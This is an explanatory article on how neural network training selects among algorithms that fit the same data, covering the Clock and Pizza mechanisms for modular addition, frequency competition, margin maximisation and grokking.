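# How training selects among algorithms that fit the same task

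## What it means for training to choose between algorithms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values and changes them little by little until the network answers a set of examples correctly. Many different settings of the weights usually do this equally well, and some of them implement different algorithms, meaning different step-by-step computations that turn the input into the output. The trained network uses one of these algorithms or a mixture of several. Researchers say that training "chooses" or "selects" an algorithm, though training is a mechanical search and involves no deliberation. Why the search stops where it does, and whether anyone could have predicted it, is an open question.

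Suppose a network is trained to read two bits and output a single bit, and its training set holds three cases: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, and 10 gives 1. Two rules fit all three cases. OR outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, and exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The rules differ only on the missing case, 11, where OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0.

A very small network can follow either rule. Give it two internal units, each of which adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation known as ReLU):

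- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ + w·h₂, where any output above one half counts as a 1

On all three training cases h₂ is zero, so the network is right for any value of the weight w. On the input 11, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 + w. The network is an OR gate if w is above −1.5 and an XOR gate if it is lower. The training data don't constrain w, so something else has to determine it.

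In this example, the training procedure chooses the algorithm. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Suppose the other weights in the example stay fixed. The loss then doesn't depend on w, so w keeps its random initial value, and the network ends as an XOR gate if that value is −2 or an OR gate if it is −1. Training often also includes weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly towards zero at every step. With weight decay, w shrinks to zero wherever it started, and the network ends as an OR gate. If w started at −2, the network's answer to 11 changes from 0 to 1 during training, even though the training loss stays the same.

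In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained image networks to reproduce a single picture, a handwritten 7. "Copy the input" and "always output this 7" both fit that example, and every network fitted it perfectly. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, learned something close to copying when they had up to five layers. With twenty layers, they produced the 7 for any input. Deep fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, also produced the 7, but shallow ones produced random noise on unfamiliar images, following neither rule. After training on 60,000 digits, the twenty-layer convolutional network did copy other kinds of images, but the fully connected networks still did not.

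### Three kinds of competition

In both examples, the competing algorithms produce the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs. This kind of competition has the most obvious practical stakes, since a network in use will receive inputs that were not in its training set.

Two algorithms can also compute the same function on every possible input and differ only in their internal steps. For example, one procedure for XOR computes OR and AND, then returns 1 when OR is true and AND is false. Another checks for "first bit without the second" and "second without the first" and returns 1 if either is true. The best-studied case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found networks that compute the same sums by two different geometric procedures, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm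 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are instances of a single, more abstract algorithm.

An algorithm is distinct from the circuit that carries it out, which is a subset of the network's weights and units. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition and found the same algorithm in circuits of very different sizes, so a different circuit is weak evidence for a different algorithm. A standard training method spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in a layer. Equalising the strength of the learning signal across units raised that figure to 254.

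Sometimes one algorithm fits the training data slightly better than the other. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predict the probabilities for the next ball. The training urns come from a fixed collection. A memorising solution stores that collection, infers which urn the balls probably came from, and predicts using that urn's proportions. A generalising solution estimates the proportions from the balls drawn so far alone.

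Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. After three reds in a row, the memorising solution puts the chance of another red at almost exactly 0.9, which is right if the balls came from the first urn. The generalising solution, if it starts with no preference among proportions, gives 0.8. If a new urn with 70% red balls yields seven reds and three blacks, the memorising solution still gives 0.9, while the generalising solution gives 0.67, much closer to the true 0.7. Memorising is the best possible strategy on the training urns, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks often do not end up with it, so fit alone does not decide which solution they learn. With many different tasks in training, networks behaved like the generalising solution, and with an intermediate number they did so for a while before shifting to memorising.

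### What a network can represent and what training finds

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or symbols, and looks up an embedding for each one, a learned list of numbers. That list starts off the residual stream, a running total at each position in the sequence to which every later component adds its output. Attention moves information between positions: each position computes how much weight to give the others and takes in a weighted average of what they hold. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, with two rounds of multiplication and a step such as ReLU between them. One attention stage and one MLP block make a layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values or units in each. Barez,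 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the resulting sum:

residual stream after layer ℓ = embeddings + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Because the parts simply add up, researchers can ask what each one contributes.

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it. Training may never find that setting, because gradient descent only reaches settings it can get to in small steps from a random start. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Theorists have constructed transformers that compute parity, but training rarely produces one, and networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones.

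Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace transformers' difficulty with some functions to average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because every change matters. For a majority vote it grows like √n, and for "report the first bit" it is 1. They proved that on long inputs even a tiny random change to a transformer's weights changes its output, in mean squared terms, by at least about the average sensitivity divided by 2n, less a correction that shrinks as the network gets wider. Without the correction, this bound is one half for parity and almost zero for the first bit. Weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points, because the settings right next to them compute something else.

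Training can fail to find a solution that a network's architecture can represent. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The two-layer design reached 100% when they trained it on examples with the working written out and gradually deleted the working during training, so suitable weights existed for that design. The format of the text can also be an obstacle. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, raised a six-layer transformer's accuracy on the same task from 1% to 89% by putting a space between digits, though the 1% figure comes from a single run.

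Bai and colleagues think that ordinary training got stuck in a local optimum, a setting from which no small change lowers the loss. Local optima cannot fully explain why some other tasks are hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines a different type of network in which no local optimum obstructs learning parity, yet gradient descent still cannot learn the family of parity functions in a polynomial number of steps. Training may therefore fail to find an algorithm even when the network can represent it.

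### How researchers identify the algorithm

The easiest test is to give the network inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree, such as 11, for which OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0. Zhang and colleagues used test images that resembled the training 7 to varying degrees, and measured how closely each output matched those of the copying rule and the constant rule. Networks of intermediate depth matched neither and behaved like edge detectors. The test covers only the inputs tried, and it can't distinguish algorithms that compute the same function.

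When a network outputs probabilities, researchers can write down an ideal predictor for each rival and measure which one the network resembles. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance. Let d(h, G) be the distance between the network's predictions and those of the ideal generalising predictor, d(h, M) its distance from the memorising one, and d(G, M) the distance between the two ideals. Then

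r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M), and the score is (r + 1)/2.

A score of 0 means that the network predicts like the generalising ideal, and 1 like the memorising one. A network that resembles neither can also score in the middle, so the absolute distances matter too. Resemblance can also mislead when the ideals make similar predictions. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) compared networks with four ideal predictors on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Some networks resembled two of the four at once, because both predictors were close to a uniform guess.

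Two networks with identical outputs may still use different mechanisms. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this with a network that only multiplies its input x by two matrices in turn, so that the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel. But the activity in the middle changes from W₁x to QW₁x, which can look entirely different. By choosing among all the weights that solve one task, they arranged this activity in the shape of an elephant. Identical internal activity can also support different functions.

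Researchers study how a network computes its answers by changing its internal activity. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with an average, to see whether the behaviour suffers. Patching copies internal activity from one run of the network into another. Satariyan and colleagues used patching to look for the carry in long multiplication. They paired problems whose digit products in a given column had the same or nearly the same sum, but whose incoming carries were 5 and 10. With a column sum of 23, a carry of 10 makes 33, so the digit is 3, while a carry of 5 makes 28, so the digit is 8. If copying one residual-stream vector changes the 3 to an 8, the vector contains information about the other problem's carry. In one middle column, copying the vector after the fifth of six layers changed the digit in this way in 84% of cases. As they point out, the vector might hold the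 column's total rather than the carry alone, and patching shows where a quantity is represented but not how the network computed it.

Interventions have two more general weaknesses. Networks often contain redundant pathways, so removing one may change little, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behaviour. Several explanations may also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error. The team also tested two candidate algorithms against its internal states, and both passed the intervention test perfectly. Nobody can search a large network this thoroughly, so passing the test there shows that an explanation works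 but doesn't rule out a rival that works equally well.

Researchers can also follow a mechanism through training. Once they understand a finished circuit, they define a measure of its growth and compute it at saved stages of the run. In modular arithmetic, such measures rise gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stays flat. But Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all of this work is retrospective, because researchers had to see the finished mechanism before they knew what to measure.

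Combining the methods helps. Gibson and colleagues compared outputs with ideal predictors, tested on unseen sequences, ablated connections one at a time and tracked attention patterns through training, and the results agreed. They also showed, in a simplified model, that two quite different circuits can both generalise optimally, so they could not have identified which one they had from success on unseen sequences alone.

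### What might decide the outcome

Explanations of selection draw on four influences, often in combination. Fit to the data matters because gradient descent lowers the training loss, which favours the algorithm that makes fewer errors on the training set. Complexity can outweigh a small advantage in fit, so training may select an algorithm that fits slightly worse but needs smaller weights or a shorter description. Wurgaft and colleagues build their account on this trade-off. Speed of learning matters because a circuit that becomes useful early removes the errors that would have driven the growth of a competing circuit, and Gibson and colleagues explain one of the boundaries between memorising and generalising this way. Random initialisation can also favour one candidate. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the strength and early growth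 of competing number representations in modular addition were enough to separate those that survived from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

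## Modular addition: the Clock, the Pizza and whether they differ

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. A network receives each number as a token with no built-in size or order, and has to learn an embedding for every number from 0 to p − 1. It gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can check a trained network on all of them.

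Training often arranges the embeddings in circles. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle wa:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face, and with k = 5, consecutive hours are 150° apart. An embedding has many dimensions, so one network can hold several circles. The Clock and the Pizza both start from these circles but use them differently.

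### Adding angles and averaging points

The Clock adds the two angles. That takes multiplication, because of the standard identities:

- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = cos wa · sin wb + sin wa · cos wb

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b, and sums above p wrap round the circle automatically. A dot product between this point and the point for each candidate c then gives

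Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in 2023 when they reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer. They attributed the multiplication to attention, where weights computed from the tokens multiply the content that the tokens carry.

The Pizza, which Zhong and colleagues described later the same year, avoids multiplying the inputs. The network averages the two points instead, and the average is

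(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. On the dial, 1 + 1 averages to a point at 30° and 8 + 6 to a point at 210°, directly opposite, although both sums are 2. (The name comes from the pairs of opposite slices that surround these lines.) The network now has to treat opposite directions as equal and double the angle, and absolute values do both. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t. Taking this difference for the average's two coordinates gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b), and repeating it with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The dot product with candidate c is then

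Pizza logit for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

ReLU units can supply the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Pizza's weakness is the extra factor in its logits, which is the distance of the average from the centre. For 8 + 6 on the dial, a − b is 2, the factor is cos 30°, and the correct answer's logit is about 0.87. For 9 + 3, the two numbers are opposite each other, the factor is cos 90°, and all twelve candidate answers get a logit of zero. The average for 2 + 8 is also at the centre, even though its answer, 10, is different. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in every case.

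A second frequency can fix this when p is odd, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite. Take 9 + 3 with p = 13, where the answer is 12. At frequency 1 the correct logit is 0.121, barely above the best wrong one at 0.107. At frequency 2 the same two numbers lie close together and the factor is 0.97. Adding the logits from both frequencies gives 1.09 for the right answer and 0.74 for the best wrong one. Adding frequencies doesn't help on the 12-hour dial, because odd frequencies contribute nothing to 9 + 3 and even ones give 0 and 6 the same logit.

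Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence on several circles in a network with p = 59. The network got 32.8% of answers right when its embedding was reduced to one circle, and 91.4% with three. They also found companion circles at double the frequency, where numbers that were opposite on the original circle coincide. The average on a companion circle, with its sign reversed, gives a logit of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer to 9 + 3 even on the 12-hour dial, where 9 and 3 are opposite. Adding half of this logit to the original circle's would keep the correct logit at 0.5 or more for every pair. But the trained network made little use of the companion circles, and got 16.7% of answers right with them alone.

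He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what happens when every frequency is present. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention on p = 23, and found all 11 frequencies among the 512 hidden units. For units that square their input, which are easier to analyse than ReLU units, the Pizza factor becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and the logit expands into

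½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c).

When summed over all frequencies, each term shrinks to a small constant except where its bracket is zero. This leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 9 + 3, the true peak is at 12 and the false peaks are at 18 and 6. The right answer still has the highest peak, but summing doesn't entirely remove the weakness.

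He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that does not depend on the sign of its input, as the Pizza requires.

### How Zhong and colleagues separated the two

*The Clock and the Pizza* mainly compares two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model A has constant attention, so it just adds the embeddings. Model B has ordinary learned attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The two models differed on two measurements.

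Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings, E(a) and E(b). A Pizza depends only on the sum E(a) + E(b), so the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings are the same. In a Clock, the effect of changing each embedding depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ. Zhong and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients over 100 random choices of a, b and c, and found 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

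Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs with the same a − b, averaged over the values of a − b and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A single ideal Pizza circle scores 0, because a − b completely determines its correct logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

They then checked the formulas directly, isolating each of Model A's three main circles in turn. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock figure is not evidence that Model A is partly a Clock, because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza.

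To find what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs, replacing the attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Attention is constant at α = 0 and fully learned at α = 1. Among transformers of width 128, with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, the measurements switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as α rose. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, the switching point rose almost linearly with width, so wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. All these networks learned the same task, so the differences in outcome came from the design and the random initialization.

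The comparison leaves out most of the trained networks, because its plots include only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy with almost perfectly circular embeddings. About 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain how those networks add. Some networks with circular embeddings seemed to be hybrids, with a few circles behaving like Clocks and the rest like Pizzas.

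### The case for a single algorithm

Finding two algorithms for one small task mattered beyond arithmetic because it seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar data learn similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis holds, explaining one network helps somewhat in explaining others. Another group of researchers has since disputed the apparent counterexample in two ways.

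One approach is to describe the computation more abstractly. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory, allows a modular sum to be split into smaller ones. For modulus 12, each number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders on division by 3 and by 4. The sum 8 + 6 = 14 leaves remainder 2 in both cases, so the answer is 2, the only number in that range with those remainders. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, but a hidden unit tuned to one frequency is active only for numbers near each other on that frequency's circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* calls such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group, and the groups overlap at the right answer.

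This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the logits are a sum of m Clock-type cosines with random frequencies. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 59, four random frequencies are enough for the correct logit to lead by more than a tenth of its value at least half the time. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether attention was constant, learned or absent. With p = 66, which is not prime, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact groups.

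This is good evidence that the designs have something in common. It doesn't show that the Clock and the Pizza are the same procedure, because an abstract algorithm in this sense is a template that leaves the details open. The paper compares it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which a programmer can write with a queue or a linked list. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza could both exist as two ways of filling in one template.

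Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, make the stronger claim that the details match too. They compared constant attention and learned attention with two attention-free designs, one that adds the two embeddings and one that concatenates them, meaning that it places them end to end. Their starting point is a model of each hidden unit in the first layer. Before the ReLU, a unit of frequency f computes

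cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where θa = 2πfa/p and θb = 2πfb/p.

The phases φ and ψ set where the unit responds most to each input. If the two phases are equal, the expression expands to

cos φ · (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ · (sin θa + sin θb).

Every unit of that frequency then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of E(a) + E(b). A table with a row for each pair of inputs and a column for each unit has rank 2, so two numbers per row are enough to rebuild it. The pairs fill a disc when plotted in those two dimensions, as the Pizza requires. If the phases are not tied together, the units mix four quantities, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb, and the rank is 4. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

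The theorem assumes that units have exactly this form, that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, and that they vary continuously. The first assumption matters most because it excludes products such as cos θa · cos θb from the first layer, and therefore excludes the Clock. Determining whether real networks contain a Clock therefore requires measurement.

Most of the measurements fit a disc rather than a torus. In networks with constant attention, learned attention or added embeddings, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among units of one frequency. These networks included the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. With concatenated embeddings, four dimensions each captured about 25%, which fits a torus.

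Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a larger comparison by recording which pair (a, b) activated each unit most strongly in trained networks. The main text gives the sample as 703 networks, but the appendix gives it as 703 of each design. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between samples that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. The distance between constant and learned attention was 0.034 in the paper's main table (0.024 in a figure caption). The concatenating design was 0.20 from constant attention and 0.17 from learned attention. A separate test that counts holes, and so can tell a disc from a circle or a torus, grouped the designs in the same way.

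Some of the original difference remains. The gap between the two kinds of attention is small but statistically significant. With learned attention, a few first-layer units contain a term in a + b of the kind a Clock would produce. When the team recomputed gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.78, not much less than the 0.97 between learned attention and plain addition of embeddings. Neither of the 2023 measurements classified every network correctly, but gradient symmetricity still detects something that the disc does not. Attention may not be the only cause, because the networks with learned attention were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay.

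Clock and Pizza may be stages of one computation. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report Pizza-like units in the first layer of both attention designs and Clock-like products in later layers and in the logits. The claim that the two are entirely separate algorithms now looks too strong, but whether they differ at all depends on which property is compared. All the designs share the same abstract template. The first-layer geometry is nearly the same for both kinds of attention and clearly different for concatenated embeddings. The output's response to a change in one input differs by degree, and it shifts with the attention rate much as Zhong and colleagues found.

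### Which frequencies win

Each of these networks also ends up with a particular set of frequencies. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct circles, and many small sets of them would solve the task. Ding and colleagues found that usually only three to five circles remain after training, and that these depend on each other. When they kept only one circle, the network failed. With two the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

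Random initialisation strongly influences which frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency in the untrained embedding, then trained repeatedly from the same embedding while redrawing the other weights and the split of the data. Initial strength correlated with survival rate at 0.85. They also rescaled a single frequency before training. It survived almost every time when raised well above the others, but rarely when pushed well below them. This is better evidence than their 83.8% accuracy in sorting survivors from the rest. If only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, a rule that always predicts extinction is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the 83.8% figure means little unless the test used equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

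Their account borrows from ecology, with frequencies as species that compete for limited room in the embedding. Wider embeddings did keep more circles. Weight decay acts as the scarcity: without it every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. They first tried to describe the growth curves with equations of the Lotka–Volterra type, the standard model of predators and prey, in which the product of two populations affects the growth of each. Those equations had so many free parameters that they overfitted, and predictions built on them soon became unstable. A simpler linear system worked well:

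dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of frequency i and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of frequency j on the growth of xᵢ. Some of the fitted effects are negative and others are positive, so certain pairs of circles help each other grow. The equations summarise finished runs but don't explain where the effects come from.

He and colleagues derive a similar contest from the training procedure itself, for squaring units that start with very small weights and see every sum. Inside one hidden unit, let α and β be the strength of a frequency in the input and output weights, and let D be the mismatch between twice the input phase and the output phase. Early in training,

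dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D itself shrinks towards zero. No other frequency appears in these equations. At this stage the contest is a race between runners who never touch, and growth speeds up with size, so a small lead becomes a large one. Of two well-aligned frequencies, suppose one starts 10% stronger. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only about tenfold. He and colleagues prove that when all the frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch wins.

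Units begin to interact once one has grown large enough to affect the output. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) models training from small weights as a repeating two-step process. First, each dormant unit aligns independently with the remaining error, until one grows large enough to become active. The active units then reduce the error together, which changes the target for the units still dormant. In networks of squaring units trained on modular addition, this process adds Fourier features (these cosine waves) in decreasing order of coefficient magnitude.

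### Does the largest margin win?

None of this explains why networks use cosine waves, since other weight settings fit every sum without them. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) propose a criterion that doesn't depend on the course of training. The margin on one sum is the correct logit minus the highest wrong logit. Because a network can inflate its margins by scaling up all its weights, the criterion fixes the total size of the weights, then selects the network whose smallest margin on any sum is largest. An earlier theorem links this criterion to training by showing that, as the penalty on weight size approaches zero, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach this maximum margin.

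Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring units and no biases. The network must have at least 4(p − 1) units, and the data must include every sum. The measure of weight size is the L₂,₃ norm, which takes the ordinary length of each unit's weight vector, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. Under these conditions the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

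and every network that reaches it has two properties. Each active unit uses a single frequency in both its input and output weights, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

Each unit uses a single frequency because spreading its limited weight budget over more than one would reduce its average contribution to the margin. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three strengths, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Splitting the budget equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2, and so each product by about 2.8. The two products then add up to only 71% of the original.

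At the maximum, every sum also has the same margin, so 9 + 3 is no harder than 8 + 6. A single Pizza circle can't give every sum the same margin. But the theorem doesn't distinguish between the Clock and the Pizza as Zhong and colleagues define them, because it applies to networks without attention.

Networks that Morwani and colleagues trained under matching conditions approached the predicted margin, with nearly all of each unit's strength in a single frequency. ReLU units with an ordinary weight penalty came close, with about 90% of a typical unit's strength in one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also partly link this result to early training. While the weights are small, reducing the loss is nearly the same as raising an average margin, which compares the correct logit with the mean of all the logits instead of with the largest incorrect logit.

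Only the prediction that every frequency appears fails to carry over. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* confirms it for networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs, where each number has its own input unit. Adding a second layer or a learned embedding reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and the paper leaves the cause an open question.

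## Grokking: a memorising circuit against a generalising one

A network trained on part of an addition table can fit that part by storing each answer separately. Often it does this first, and only much later learns a rule that fills in the rest of the table. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues gave this late jump in test accuracy its name. They trained small two-layer transformers on tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Their best-known run used half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the missing entries hardly moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

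On a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1% of the table's entries from that set increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps, compared with most of the other changes tested. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, which a full explanation of grokking has to account for.

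### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tracked the growth of the generalising circuit in their one-layer transformer, which they trained with weight decay on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The finished network used five frequencies, and two measures showed how much of the work those frequencies were doing at each stage of the run:

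- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output. It falls as the generalising circuit improves.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests what is left on the training sums. It stays low as long as the network can answer them from memory.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was relying less on memory and more on the rule to produce its training answers. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and test loss fell steeply.

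Test accuracy therefore jumped during the clean-up, when the generalising circuit had already formed. Until the clean-up, the memorising circuit was still adding wrong scores to the model's outputs for sums that were not in the training data.

Grokking depended on the amount of data and the type of regularisation. With 60% or more of the sums in training, the network generalised without delay, and with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay the network never grokked, and excluded loss never rose. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) could not.

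### Why the generalising circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the clean-up by comparing what the two circuits cost. The training loss with weight decay is

total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · (weight norm)²,

where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy falls as the network gives the right answers more probability. Once every training answer is right, scaling up the logits lowers it further, but that takes larger weights, which the other term penalises.

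Suppose two circuits both answer every training example correctly, but one produces larger logits from the same weight norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient. Strengthening it while weakening the other can keep the logits unchanged and reduce the weight-norm penalty, so gradient descent moves weight towards the efficient circuit. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but forms more slowly, the network memorises first and generalises later.

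They tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The memorising table needed twice as much norm but its strength could grow faster, and the simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the generalising table need more norm instead, test loss stayed high throughout. When both tables could grow equally fast, the delay disappeared. Because they set the norm requirements and growth rates by hand, the simulation shows that these conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

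Once the training set is large enough, a circuit that computes the rule needs less weight than one that memorises the examples. When a new example is added, the rule circuit already gets it right and needs no change, but the memorising circuit usually gets it wrong and needs extra weight to store it. The weight needed to memorise therefore grows with the number of examples, while the weight needed to compute the rule stays the same.

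Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, memorising requires 0.5 units of squared norm per example and the generalising circuit requires 400 units in total. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 |

The critical dataset size is 400/0.5 = 800 examples. Below it the memorising circuit has the smaller squared weight norm, and above it the generalising circuit does. In a real network, each extra example need not add the same amount to the memorising circuit's squared norm. Weight decay multiplies both squared norms by λ/2, which cancels when they are compared. On this account, stronger weight decay should therefore change how fast the network reaches the circuit with the smaller norm, but not the critical size.

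### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test the claim about how much weight norm each circuit needs, Varma and colleagues needed networks containing only one of the circuits. They trained some on random labels, so that there was no rule to learn, and others on large datasets until more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed more weight norm to produce a given logit, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied greatly with the random seed, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

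The account also implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if it continues training on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset of the same sums, which gave the networks nothing new to learn. On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop came at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they saw the same pattern in most of the nine other tasks they tested.

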